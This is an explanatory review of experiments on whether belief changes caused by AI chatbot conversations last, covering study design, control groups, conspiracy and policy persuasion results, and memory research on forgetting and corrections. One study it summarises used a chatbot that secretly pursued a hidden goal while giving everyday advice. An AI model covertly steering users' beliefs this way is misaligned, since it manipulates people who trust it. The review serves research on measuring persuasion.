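# Delayed follow-up designs for measuring lasting effects of AI conversations on belief

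## Why a rating taken right after a conversation does not show what lasts

A delayed follow-up design is an experiment that measures a belief at least three times: before an attempt to change it, within minutes afterwards, and again days, weeks or months later. The last measurement shows how much of the change remains. Political scientists have used such designs to study doorstep canvassing, and since about 2024 researchers have applied them to conversations with AI chatbots. A chatbot can argue a case at length with anyone willing to talk to it, and experiments have repeatedly found that people answer political and factual questions differently after such a conversation. Far fewer experiments have measured whether the change lasted.

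Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran one of the larger experiments of this kind. Participants first rated their agreement with one of ten statements about UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, assigned at random, with an AI system that argued for the statement, a human who did the same, or ChatGPT-4o on a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement again. Averaged over the first two experiments, the final ratings of people who had talked to the persuasive AI were 13.9 points higher than those of people who had discussed the neutral topic.

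The immediate effect is the difference in average belief between randomly assigned groups, measured minutes after the conversation. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, including traits nobody measured. The conversation is then the only systematic difference between the groups, so researchers can attribute the difference in belief to it.

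The control group has a neutral chat. Like the other group, its participants spend time typing to a chatbot and answer the same question twice. Any effect of those experiences on the answers occurs in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

Researchers use the first rating, called the baseline, to adjust for the fact that some people already agreed with the statement, which makes the estimate more precise. The baseline does not define the effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) also compared average opinion across groups after the conversation and adjusted for opinion before it. The study had 76,977 participants, and the chats averaged nine minutes.

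### What an immediate change may contain

Suppose one participant answers 50 before the conversation and 65 after it. The person may well have revised a belief after hearing something new and thinking it over, but at least three other things can produce the same 15-point increase.

One reason an immediate rating does not show what lasts is that the arguments are still fresh. Few people have an exact number in mind for how much they agree with a housing policy, so when asked for one, they base it on whatever they can think of at the time. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Someone who gives a rating a minute later can draw on many of these claims, which heavily favor one side. The rating is sincere, and the person might vote the same way if they had to vote that minute, but they will probably have forgotten most of the claims by the following week.

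Participants may also change their ratings out of politeness, or because they guess what the researchers hope to find. Psychologists call the result a demand effect. It is a natural suspicion here because, after a quarter of an hour of conversation, the chatbot's aim is fairly obvious. The general evidence suggests that the problem is real but small. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, told some of their more than 12,000 participants what the researchers were looking for, and the treatment effects did not change. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately influenced participants' guesses about the study's aim in 11 standard tasks and estimated bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely answers spread.) Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight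 weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured an immediate effect of 0.36 standard deviations from one openly persuasive AI conversation. If the 0.13 figure applied to such conversations, demand could account for a noticeable part of the effect, but far from all of it. Whether it applies is uncertain, because standard laboratory tasks put participants under less social pressure than a courteous conversation partner does. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), who review the wider literature in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also conclude that the potential impact is limited.

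Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, showed some participants the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for. If people mostly shifted their answers to be agreeable, knowing that position should have made the shift larger. Instead, the average shift fell from 12.6 points to 6.3. This makes it hard to believe that participants simply go along with any purpose they can detect. It is not a clean test of demand effects, though, because the purpose they saw was a campaign's, and people may not want to please a campaign.

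The last component is random error, since people do not place a slider on the same spot twice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recorded belief before and after 1,035 conversations in which people asked a chatbot for everyday advice. In some of these conversations, the chatbot was secretly pursuing another goal. The median change was close to zero, but individual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. That spread must include both real changes in opposite directions and random error. Random errors mostly cancel in the average of a large group, so they make the estimate of an immediate effect less certain without pushing it up or down. But a 15-point rise in a single participant's rating may be only random error.

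A month's delay affects these parts of the rating differently. The lopsided recall should mostly fade. Politeness should fade too, since the conversation is long over, but the same researchers are still asking the same question, and a participant who remembers the last answer may repeat it. The random error in the first rating does not carry over, because the second rating has its own. A revised belief is the most likely to last.

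But a sincerely revised belief can also fade. People forget their reasons, hear the other side, or drift back to what their friends think. A follow-up is therefore better evidence about the part of an effect that lasts than about the part that fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, mostly about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp among those who answered. They argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please, which seems right for the remaining 1.9 points. The other 11 points are much harder to interpret. Some of that change may never have been belief and some may have been sincere belief that faded, and the ratings look the same either way. An effect that began as fresh recall can also last, since a person can forget every argument and keep the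 conclusion.

### What a follow-up can measure

Researchers call each round of measurement a wave. Adding one wave after a delay lets them estimate three different things, and it helps to decide in advance which one they want.

Like the immediate effect, the delayed effect is the average belief in the treated group minus the average belief in the control group, but it is measured at the follow-up. The retained share is the delayed effect divided by the immediate effect. The third quantity, the share of people still changed, needs more care than the other two.

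An invented example shows how the first two work. Two groups start with an average rating of 50. One talks to a persuasive AI and the other has a control conversation.

| Average agreement (0–100) | Before | Minutes after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 50 | 63 | 59 |
| Control group | 50 | 51 | 55 |

Four of these means do the work:

- immediate effect = 63 − 51 = 12 pp
- delayed effect = 59 − 55 = 4 pp
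- retained share = 4 ÷ 12, or about 33%

If the researchers had no control group and compared the treated people with their own baseline, they would see a rise of 13 points straight after the conversation and 9 points a month later. They would report that 69% of the change had lasted, which is about twice the true figure. The control group's average rose by 5 points over the month with nobody trying to persuade it, perhaps because the issue was in the news. The treated group lived through the same month, so its 9-point rise includes this background change as well as the lasting effect of the conversation.

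Drift can also hide a lasting effect. If events had moved both groups down, to 50 for the treated group and 46 for the control group, the treated group would be back at its baseline. A before-and-after comparison would then show no change, even though the delayed effect would still be 4 pp.

Belief can change in the control groups of real experiments too, sometimes within minutes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant had said they believed, in chats averaging 8.4 minutes. Belief fell by 21.43% in the first study's treated group and 19.41% in the second's. It also fell by 1.04% and 2.94% in the control groups, whose participants had only discussed a neutral topic. One likely contributor is that the researchers kept only people who rated their belief above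 the midpoint of 50. This cutoff would admit someone who usually answers 48 but happened to put 55 that day, and exclude someone who usually answers 52 but happened to put 45. When asked again, such a sample tends to give slightly lower ratings even without treatment, which is called regression to the mean. Subtracting the control group's change from the treated group's removes this drop, whatever caused it.

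(Those percentages come from the original article. *Science*, which published it, has since issued an expression of concern, which Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, traces to inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset. In their corrected data, released in September 2026, Costello and colleagues put the main sample at 2,044 people instead of 2,190. The headline reduction of about 20% and its persistence at two months still stand.)

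The retained share is meaningful only if both effects are measured in the same people, because those who return for a follow-up may have reacted differently from those who do not. Both Hackenburg teams restricted their durability estimates in this way. The share also doesn't show how large the remaining effect is. A conversation that moves people by 15 pp and keeps a tenth of that effect leaves 1.5 pp, while one that moves them by 6 pp and keeps half leaves 3 pp. When the immediate effect is close to zero, the ratio becomes unreliable, since almost any delayed effect is large relative to it. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment on political dialogue with AI, may be an example. Chats that argued in line with participants' own attitudes immediately softened their feelings towards the other side. Having participants write arguments against their own position seemed to produce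 gains in perspective-taking that came later and lasted longer. The evidence is exploratory and still needs a larger sample, but if it holds up, an immediate rating would have favoured the approach with the less durable effect.

The delayed effect and the retained share do not show how the change is spread across people. An average change of 4 percentage points can mean that everyone moved by 4 points, or that one person in ten moved by 40 and the rest did not move. For many purposes, the second is more worrying. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could substantially raise or lower average belief in a conspiracy theory, but that large individual changes were more common when the AI argued against the theory.

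Researchers can estimate how many people a conversation moved past a threshold by subtracting the share of the control group past it from the share of the treated group. In the first of the 2024 conspiracy studies, 27.4% of treated participants fell below the midpoint after the conversation, against 2.4% of the control group, so the conversation accounts for about 25 in every 100. A follow-up repeats this comparison in both groups. Tracking only the treated participants who crossed the midpoint would exaggerate how much the persuasion faded. Some of them crossed only because of random error in that day's rating, and they will move back at the next one even if their belief has not changed since.

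### Why duration matters

Two chatbots could each shift beliefs by 12 percentage points on a test given right after the conversation, even if the first chatbot's effect is gone within an hour and the second's is still there a year later. A developer or regulator who looked only at the immediate ratings would treat the two as equally risky.

How much it matters whether an effect lasts depends on when the person acts. In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children straight after the conversation, and talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group. A change of mind that lasted five minutes would have been enough to produce this result. It would also be enough for a scam that ends with a bank transfer, or a purchase made inside the chat. To affect a vote three weeks away, or a decision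 about whether to vaccinate a child next spring, the change has to last until then. If an AI system talks someone into a conspiracy theory and the belief is gone by evening, the harm is probably slight unless they acted on it that day, whereas a belief that lasts a year gives them far more time to act on it and pass it on.

Even so, studies normally stop at the immediate rating. Velez and colleagues describe the single-conversation survey experiment as the conventional approach to studying AI persuasion. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) observe in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most studies in the field treat persuasion as a short-term change in attitude and measure it with before-and-after surveys. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure experiment had no follow-up, so it cannot show whether the advantage of knowing the chatbot's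 instructions would last a week.

Shen and colleagues list the lack of a later measurement among their study's limitations. To guard against short-lived reactions, they put distractor questions at the start of the study and, after the conversation, asked participants to reflect on it in their own words. Neither step put any time between the conversation and the second rating. Without a later measurement, they write, their data cannot establish whether the recorded changes reflect "durable attitude revision or transient compliance".

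## What follow-ups of AI conversations have found

The few follow-ups of AI conversations have found very different results. In one experiment, belief in conspiracy theories was about as low two months after the conversation as it was within minutes of it. In others, more than half of the change in opinions on UK policy had disappeared after one month, and most of the rest had disappeared after ten months.

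### Conspiracy beliefs

Costello and colleagues have the most durable result so far. They asked participants to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each description in one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. The researchers then gave the model each participant's rating and reasons, and instructed it to argue the participant out of the theory over three rounds. People in the control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats.

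The headline reduction of about 20% comes from all 2,190 believers, but the researchers recontacted only the participants in the first of their two experiments. That experiment had 774 people in the analysis, of whom 631 answered again after ten days and 529 after two months. (These figures predate the corrected dataset.)

Right after the conversation, belief was 16.8 points lower in the treated group than in the control group. The estimated change between the immediate rating and the two-month rating was only 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that the data leave plausible) from −2.24 to 2.31. Even a five-point rebound, which would have undone less than a third of the effect, is well outside that interval.

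This result is about ratings over time, so a downward drift in the control group could still hide some fading of the effect. Another outcome from the same experiment provides a check. At every wave, participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, and Costello and colleagues analyzed the ones each person had believed at the start, excluding the theory they had discussed with the chatbot. Immediately after the conversation, belief in these other theories had dropped by 9.39 points in the treated group and 3.32 points in the control group, a gap of about 6.1 points. Two months later the gap was 5.3 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 8.4. Almost 90% of the gap therefore remained, although the interval is wide and the immediate figure includes people who later dropped out. This lasting difference is also harder to attribute to remembered rebuttals, because the chatbot had not argued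 about these theories.

By the two-month wave, 32.1% of treated participants and 31.1% of control participants had dropped out. Costello and colleagues reran the analysis assuming that everyone who dropped out had fully returned to their original belief, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. But they assumed that 14% were missing, less than half the two-month loss, so this is a weaker test of the two-month result. With 32% missing, the same assumption would leave about 11 of the 16.8 points, still a large effect, provided that the people who did return had kept the whole effect.

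A closely related experiment produced a less durable change. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, including all three of the 2024 researchers, describe it in the Anti-Defamation League's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study. The researchers recruited 1,224 US adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. As before, participants wrote down their belief and their evidence for it and rated their confidence. They were then randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk the belief, and another talked to it about working from home. The third only read a statement that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments against it.

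According to Ynetnews' *Brief chat with AI significantly reduces belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, belief fell by 16%, and around half of that drop remained a month later. The second figure is rounded and comes from a news report that gives no interval, so it is limited evidence. Still, it is well below the 2024 result, in which nearly all of the drop lasted, even though the two studies had almost the same design.

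### Opinions on policy

In their 2025 study of UK political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first of three experiments one month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Among participants whose conversations covered ten policy statements that the researchers had picked from opinion polls, 36% of the immediate effect remained, compared with 42% among those whose conversations drew on a much larger pool of issues. Because these figures are similar, the fading is unlikely to be specific to the ten statements.

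The researchers present the follow-up as a check that conversations with AI can cause durable changes in attitude. It shows that they can, since both remaining effects were clearly above zero, but most of the effect had gone within a month. In another comparison in the same experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.94 pp (41%) more than reading a 200-word message written by the model. That puts the immediate effect of the conversation at around 10 pp, so about 4 pp would have been left after a month.

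The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, who ranged from ordinary survey participants to champion debaters and professional canvassers. The team invited everyone back five to ten months after the conversations. In the three experiments on policy, 2,782 of the original 4,055 participants (about 69%) returned and answered the same three agreement questions again for each issue they had discussed.

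At follow-up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points (pp) to 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp (interval −1.1 to 1.9) and was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI's lead over the humans had shrunk from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp.

The AI effect retained 14% of its size immediately after the conversation, and the human effect retained 5%. These estimates are too imprecise to show that an argument lasts longer when it comes from an AI. The interval for the human share extends up to 26%, and the interval for the AI share extends down to 3%. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that AI retained at least as large a share as humans did.

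The researchers did not preregister this follow-up. For the original experiments, they had publicly recorded in advance how they would collect and analyse the data, which limits researchers' freedom to try several analyses and report the one they like best. In the follow-up, they reused the statistical models from those plans and replaced the immediate rating with the later one. This removed much of that freedom, but they had no registered plan for whether and when to recontact people. The main finding, that most of the effect disappeared, hardly depends on such choices. The claim that some of AI's effect survived is more sensitive to them, because its interval starts at only 0.4 pp.

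Participants could take part several times, on a different issue each time, and the 4,055 people held 16,088 conversations. Many of those who had a neutral chat about one issue must therefore have talked to a persuader about another. This is an efficient way to run an expensive experiment, and it probably does little harm when the issues are unrelated. But the 2024 conspiracy experiment showed that persuasion can spill over to topics nobody discussed, and any spillover here would blur the difference between the treated and control ratings.

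People who had talked to an AI returned for the follow-up at the same rate as people who had talked to a human. AI's lead over the humans also remained when the researchers reweighted the sample and when they calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted it.

Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, when participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give any part of it to Save the Children. The difference between AI and the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence right after the conversation to 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. As much as a third of AI's original lead could therefore have survived undetected.

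Donations are also not quite comparable with the other outcomes, because people who receive a second bonus are making a new decision rather than answering the same question again, as they do when they re-rate a policy. Someone who gave generously the first time may feel that once was enough, and so could give less even if their opinion of the charity hasn't changed.

### Moral judgments, support for refugees and political confidence

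Several smaller studies looked at other kinds of belief. In the third experiment of *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026), UK participants talked to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in one of several conversation styles. The most effective was a twelve-round role-play that took participants through a refugee's experience in the first person, with scenes such as leaving home or arriving at a border. Compared with a chat about cats and dogs, it raised support for refugees by 7.7 pp immediately and by 5.9 pp two weeks later. The effects on support for refugee-related policies were 7.6 pp and 9.6 pp.

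Of the 554 participants, 521 answered the follow-up, but none of the two-week effects was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several styles at once. One reason is that they deliberately left out a baseline rating, so that participants would have no earlier answer to stick to. This meant they could not adjust for participants' initial feelings about refugees, which made the estimates less precise. The estimated policy effect grew over the two weeks, but random error is a likelier explanation than a real increase. The researchers calculate that they would need about 200 people in each group to settle the matter.

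In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o. One judged actions by whether they follow moral rules (deontological), and the other judged them by their consequences (utilitarian). Each of 124 participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one version and gave a verdict on each dilemma afterwards. Two weeks later they judged the same dilemmas alone. The researchers used the participants' answers to calculate separate scores for rule-based and consequence-based thinking.

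The two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based thinking right after the conversations and by 0.53 two weeks later. The gap in consequence-based thinking fell from 0.98 to 0.73. All 124 participants have data at every wave. Lyu and colleagues interpret the persistence as a sign of deep internalization, and they describe the effect on consequence-based thinking as stable because its decline was not statistically significant. Both interpretations are a little too strong. With about 60 people per group, a moderate decline could easily fail to reach significance. Some participants may also have repeated verdicts they remembered, because the dilemmas were the same, although the researchers consider two weeks long enough to limit this.

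The effect sizes are also hard to compare with those from other studies. Lyu and colleagues had no neutral-chat group, so the gaps are between people whom two chatbots had pulled in different directions. Participants also had unusually many exchanges, averaging about 49 each, compared with three rounds in the 2024 conspiracy experiment.

AI conversations can affect how firmly people hold their views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken participants' existing views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. The AI lowered their confidence in those views but showed no sign of being able to raise it. The loss lasted for up to 21 days. A follow-up that asked only for agreement on a 0–100 scale might have missed this, because people can become less sure of a position without changing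 their rating.

The longest of the smaller studies is a master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025). Sheen had GPT-3.5 argue with participants about free trade and about legal markets for kidneys, and measured their attitudes immediately and after one, seven and eighteen weeks. The chatbot used utilitarian, deontological, emotional or narrative arguments. All four kinds changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes were still there after a week. At seven weeks only the narrative arguments had a detectable effect, but at eighteen weeks there was still a shift across all four kinds combined. These results can be consistent because pooling the groups makes the estimate more precise. A small lasting effect can show up in the whole sample even when it is too small to detect in most of the groups.

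The follow-ups are listed by length of delay. Return rates are shares of the people in the original analysis.

| Delay | Study | Topic and model | Compared with | Returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories; GPT-4 Turbo | Neutral chat | 631 of 774 (82%) | No detectable fading |
| 2 weeks | Bashardoust and colleagues | Support for refugees, role-play; gpt-oss-20b | Neutral chat | 521 of 554 (94%) | 7.7 pp → 5.9 pp, the latter not statistically significant |
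| 2 weeks | Lyu and colleagues | Moral dilemmas; GPT-4o | Chatbot with the rival moral theory | 124 of 124 | Gaps of 0.90 → 0.53 and 0.98 → 0.73 standard deviations |
| Up to 21 days | *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Confidence in political views | Non-political chat | – | Confidence still lower |
| 1 month | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | UK policy; GPT-4o | No persuasive chat | – | 36% and 42% of the effect left |
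| 1 month | Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic conspiracy theories; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Neutral chat or bare warning | – | About 50% of the effect left |
| 2 months | Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories; GPT-4 Turbo | Neutral chat | 529 of 774 (68%) | No detectable fading |
| 18 weeks | Sheen | Kidney markets and free trade; GPT-3.5 | – | – | Shift still present with all arguments pooled |
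| 4.5 months | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Donations; Claude Opus 4.6 | Neutral chat | – | 21.3 pence → no detectable effect |
| 5–10 months | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | UK policy; several models | Neutral chat | 2,782 of 4,055 (69%) | 12.9 pp → 1.9 pp |

### Why the conspiracy effect lasted and the policy effects faded

The conspiracy and policy experiments differ in at least five ways that could explain the gap in their results. They had different delays, and their control groups may have changed differently over time. The conspiracy experiment asked about a factual claim, while the policy experiments asked about an opinion. The conspiracy experiment also included only people who already believed the theory, and its chatbot tailored evidence to each person's own reasons. No researcher has yet varied these factors one at a time and then followed people up, but existing results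 narrow down the possible explanations.

Delay is the easiest explanation to rule out for the difference between conspiracy beliefs and policy opinions, because the more lasting effect was measured later. Belief in conspiracy theories had not recovered after two months, while opinions on policy had moved more than halfway back after one. A longer delay may well explain why the 2026 follow-up found less of the effect left than the 2025 one, with 14% remaining after ten months compared with about 40% after one. But the models and prompts also differed, so the two results should not be treated as points on a single decline.

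The control groups are a more serious possible explanation. If only 40% of the conspiracy effect had really lasted, as in the policy study, the gap between the groups would have been about 7 points at two months instead of 16.8. Since the treated group's ratings stayed flat, belief in the control group would have to have dropped by about 10 points without anyone arguing against it. That is hard to believe, and it does not fit the 12.7 points that Costello and colleagues found even after assuming that the missing participants had gone back to their old beliefs. A little fading could have gone undetected because of the control group, but not enough to make the two results alike.

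The remaining explanations are the factual claim, the tailored evidence and the selection of believers, and each is plausible. Someone who believes in a conspiracy because of one odd detail may have no reason to return to it after hearing an ordinary explanation of that detail, especially when the explanation is tailored to the point that convinced them. A view on housing policy also depends on values and trade-offs, which a few new facts do not settle. Believers also had a definite position to give up. Many participants in the policy studies probably had no firm opinion, so more of their shift may have come from arguments still fresh in memory.

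All three features occur together in the 2024 experiment, so its data cannot show which of them mattered. In the antisemitism study, Rabb and colleagues also recruited believers, asked them for their evidence, and had a chatbot rebut a factual claim, but only about half of the effect remained after a month. That is closer to the policy result than to the earlier conspiracy result. If the rough figure is right, the three features together are not enough to make a change last.

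Something else must then explain why the two conspiracy studies had different results. One possibility is identity. Antisemitic theories often go together with a wider hostility towards Jews, which correcting the facts may leave partly in place and which could strengthen the belief again. In the 2024 experiments, the immediate effect was smaller among people who called their theory important to their view of the world. This fits the idea but does not test it, because a small effect can still last. The studies also used different models, and participants in 2024 could name any theory, whereas the antisemitism study offered a list of six.

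In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested tailoring separately by randomly varying whether the chatbot had information about the person it was talking to. In one version, which was close to the 2024 method, the model received the participant's starting rating and a written explanation of it. Averaged over all versions, personalization added only 0.43 pp to the immediate effect. So if tailored evidence is why the conspiracy effect lasted, it would have to make a change more durable while barely making it larger. That is possible, but the 0.43 pp figure is no evidence for it, because it is based on ratings taken right after the conversation.

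The smaller studies make the distinction between facts and opinions less clear. Sheen still found a shift after eighteen weeks on free trade and kidney markets, which are policy questions. The role-play about refugees contained hardly any factual argument, yet its estimated effects shrank little or not at all in two weeks. Neither result is precise enough to overturn the pattern in the larger experiments, but they make it risky to assume that policy attitudes generally fade, since the evidence for this comes mainly from two studies of UK issues by overlapping teams.

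Selection is the one explanation that researchers could examine without running a new experiment. The 2026 sample includes many people who initially opposed the policy statement. They resemble the conspiracy believers in that the AI argued against a view they already held. Of these opponents, 48% supported the statement after talking to the AI. If selection explains the difference in durability, the retained share should be much higher among them than among people who started out undecided or in favour. Hackenburg and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could calculate this share by comparing these opponents with those who had a neutral chat. The estimate would be imprecise because the effect remaining in the whole sample was only 1.9 pp, but a retained share close to that of the conspiracy experiment would stand out.

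Researchers would need a new experiment to separate the effect of arguing about facts rather than opinions from the effect of tailoring evidence to the person. They could recruit people who believe a factual claim, such as that a new housing development will raise local rents, and who also oppose the development. They could randomly assign a chatbot to argue about either the claim or whether the development should go ahead, and to answer either the participant's own reasons or the most common reasons. If every version used the same model, control conversation and follow-ups after one and two months, any difference in how much of the effect lasted would come from the topic or the tailoring.

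## Why a changed belief fades or stays

A changed belief may fade because people forget what changed it. If so, belief should decline together with memory, and psychologists have been measuring forgetting since 1880. Other explanations lead to different predictions, and according to one, a message can become more persuasive after it has ended.

### Forgetting is fast at first

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, ran the first rigorous experiments on forgetting with himself as the only subject. He learned rows of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned the same rows again. He measured his memory by how much less time he needed the second time:

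- savings = (first learning time − relearning time) ÷ first learning time

Someone who needs 20 minutes to learn a row at first and 15 minutes to relearn it a week later has savings of 25%. The method can detect memories too weak for a recall test, because a person who can't recite the row may still relearn it quickly.

In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) repeated Ebbinghaus’ experiment as closely as they could. Dros, who was 22, spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists of syllables.

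| Savings after | 20 minutes | 1 day | 6 days | 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebbinghaus | 58% | 34% | 25% | 21% |
| Dros | 47% | 32% | 17% | 4% |

Ebbinghaus and Dros both lost more in the first 20 minutes than in the month that followed. After 31 days, Dros's savings were 4%, well below Ebbinghaus's figure and the 20% and 26% of two people in an earlier German replication. This is possibly because he learned all his 31-day lists near the start of the project and relearned them a month later, when every list was taking him longer to learn. After correcting for this, Murre and Dros get about 14%.

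People probably forget arguments about housing policy more slowly than nonsense syllables, because the arguments mean something. But if beliefs fade in a similar pattern, much of the loss happens in the first hours and days, before most follow-ups begin. Follow-ups at one and two months could then give nearly the same result even though most of the effect had already gone. In the 2024 conspiracy experiment, however, belief in the conspiracy did not recover even between the immediate rating and day ten. Participants had surely forgotten many of the chatbot's points by then, so their lowered belief cannot have depended on remembering all of them.

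### People who accept a correction can drift back

Research on corrections links forgetting to belief more directly. People who read that a claim is false usually believe it less, but many drift back towards their old view over the following weeks, which psychologists call belief regression.

Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, tested whether people drift back toward a false belief because they forget the correction. They had 410 Americans rate 16 false statements, such as that mercury in vaccines can cause harm, and 16 true ones from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Participants then read a short text on each statement that labeled it true or false and explained why. Immediately afterward and again a month later, they rated the statements and said whether each had been labeled true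 or false. Another 202 people gave the belief ratings without reading the texts.

The researchers calculated how much of each person's change had reversed:

- belief regression = (delayed rating − immediate rating) ÷ (first rating − immediate rating)

A person whose rating falls from 7 to 2 and is back at 4 a month later has regained 2 of the 5 points lost, a regression of 40%. This is roughly 100% minus the retained share, but it is calculated from each person's own ratings and does not subtract drift in the control group.

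People who remembered the corrections less well after a month had gone back further toward their original beliefs. The correlation was 0.58, so memory accounted for about a third of the differences in how far people went back. Random error in the two measures makes the correlation look weaker than it is. After adjusting for that error, Swire-Thompson and colleagues estimated that memory accounted for 66% of the differences.

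The researchers also looked at what participants remembered about the false statements they believed. Participants believed 12% of the false statements right after the corrections and 27% a month later. The share they believed despite remembering that the researchers had labeled them false barely changed, from 7% to 6%. The share they believed and misremembered as labeled true rose from 4% to nearly 16%, which accounts for almost three-quarters of the overall increase. In the remaining cases, people were unsure what they had read. Few people therefore seem to have remembered the correction but stopped trusting it.

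But the causation could partly run the other way. Someone who has come to believe a claim again may conclude that the researchers said it was true. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the memory or the belief questions came first, but people could make this inference in either order.

Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* because they randomly varied the form of the correction. In two experiments, 351 and 369 Americans rated false headlines, saw corrections, rated the headlines again and came back after a week or a month. Some corrections repeated the false detail and labeled it false, some gave only the true detail, and some showed the false detail followed by the true one.

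Immediately afterward, repeating only the false detail lowered belief as much as showing both details, and more than giving only the true one. A month later, showing both was clearly best, and repeating the false detail no longer worked better than giving the true one. Immediate ratings alone would have missed the advantage of showing both details over repeating only the false one. People were also best at recognizing the combined corrections later, and worst at recognizing those that only repeated the false detail. Wahlheim and colleagues showed the combined corrections for 16 seconds instead of 8, so the extra time may have helped.

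The experiments also allow comparisons within the same person. A month later, participants' belief was still low for headlines they remained certain had been corrected, but was back at about its starting level for headlines where they had been certain on the day and no longer were. Differences between attentive and inattentive people cannot easily explain this, since each participant remembered some corrections and forgot others.

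These results suggest that belief change from AI conversations should fade most among people who no longer remember what the chatbot told them. This prediction fits a debunking chat better than a political one. A correction includes a short verdict, "this is false," that a person can remember without the details, whereas a conversation about rent control offers a set of considerations that may be harder to remember for a month.

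### Boosters, memory and motivation

Researchers can test the role of memory more directly by refreshing it and seeing whether the effect lasts longer. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that did this, with 11,759 participants in total. The experiments tested psychological inoculation, which warns people that someone may try to mislead them and shows them a weakened example of the method. The inoculation was a text, a game or a video, and the delays were about 10 and 30 days. Some participants received a booster after about 10 days.

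In the first experiment, participants either read a text that prepared them for misinformation about climate science or did a word-sorting task. Later they read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about human-caused global warming, then estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that it is happening. Maertens and colleagues used separate groups for each delay, so nobody took the final test twice.

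The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the inoculated and control groups for the three experiments with the most detailed results.

| Format | People | Immediately | 8–9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1,825 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 674 | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video (fifth experiment) | 2,220 | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

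About half of the text's effect was gone after eight days, but only another 14% faded over the next three weeks. This resembles Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, although the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the last estimate runs from 0.09 to 0.47, and nearly half of the participants due back at that point had dropped out or missed the window.

In the game Bad News, people play a producer of fake news and learn six common tricks by using them. The game made players better at spotting unreliable posts, but after nine days the effect was no longer statistically significant. The groups averaged 135 people instead of the planned 220, so the study could have missed a small remaining effect.

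The other three experiments used a video about emotionally manipulative language. A 30-second version worked as well as the full version, which was nearly two minutes long. Maertens and colleagues conclude that the videos' effects generally lost significance within two weeks, but in the fifth experiment 78% of the effect remained after 29 days. Everyone in that experiment had also taken the test on the first day, and the researchers think that taking it acted as a booster.

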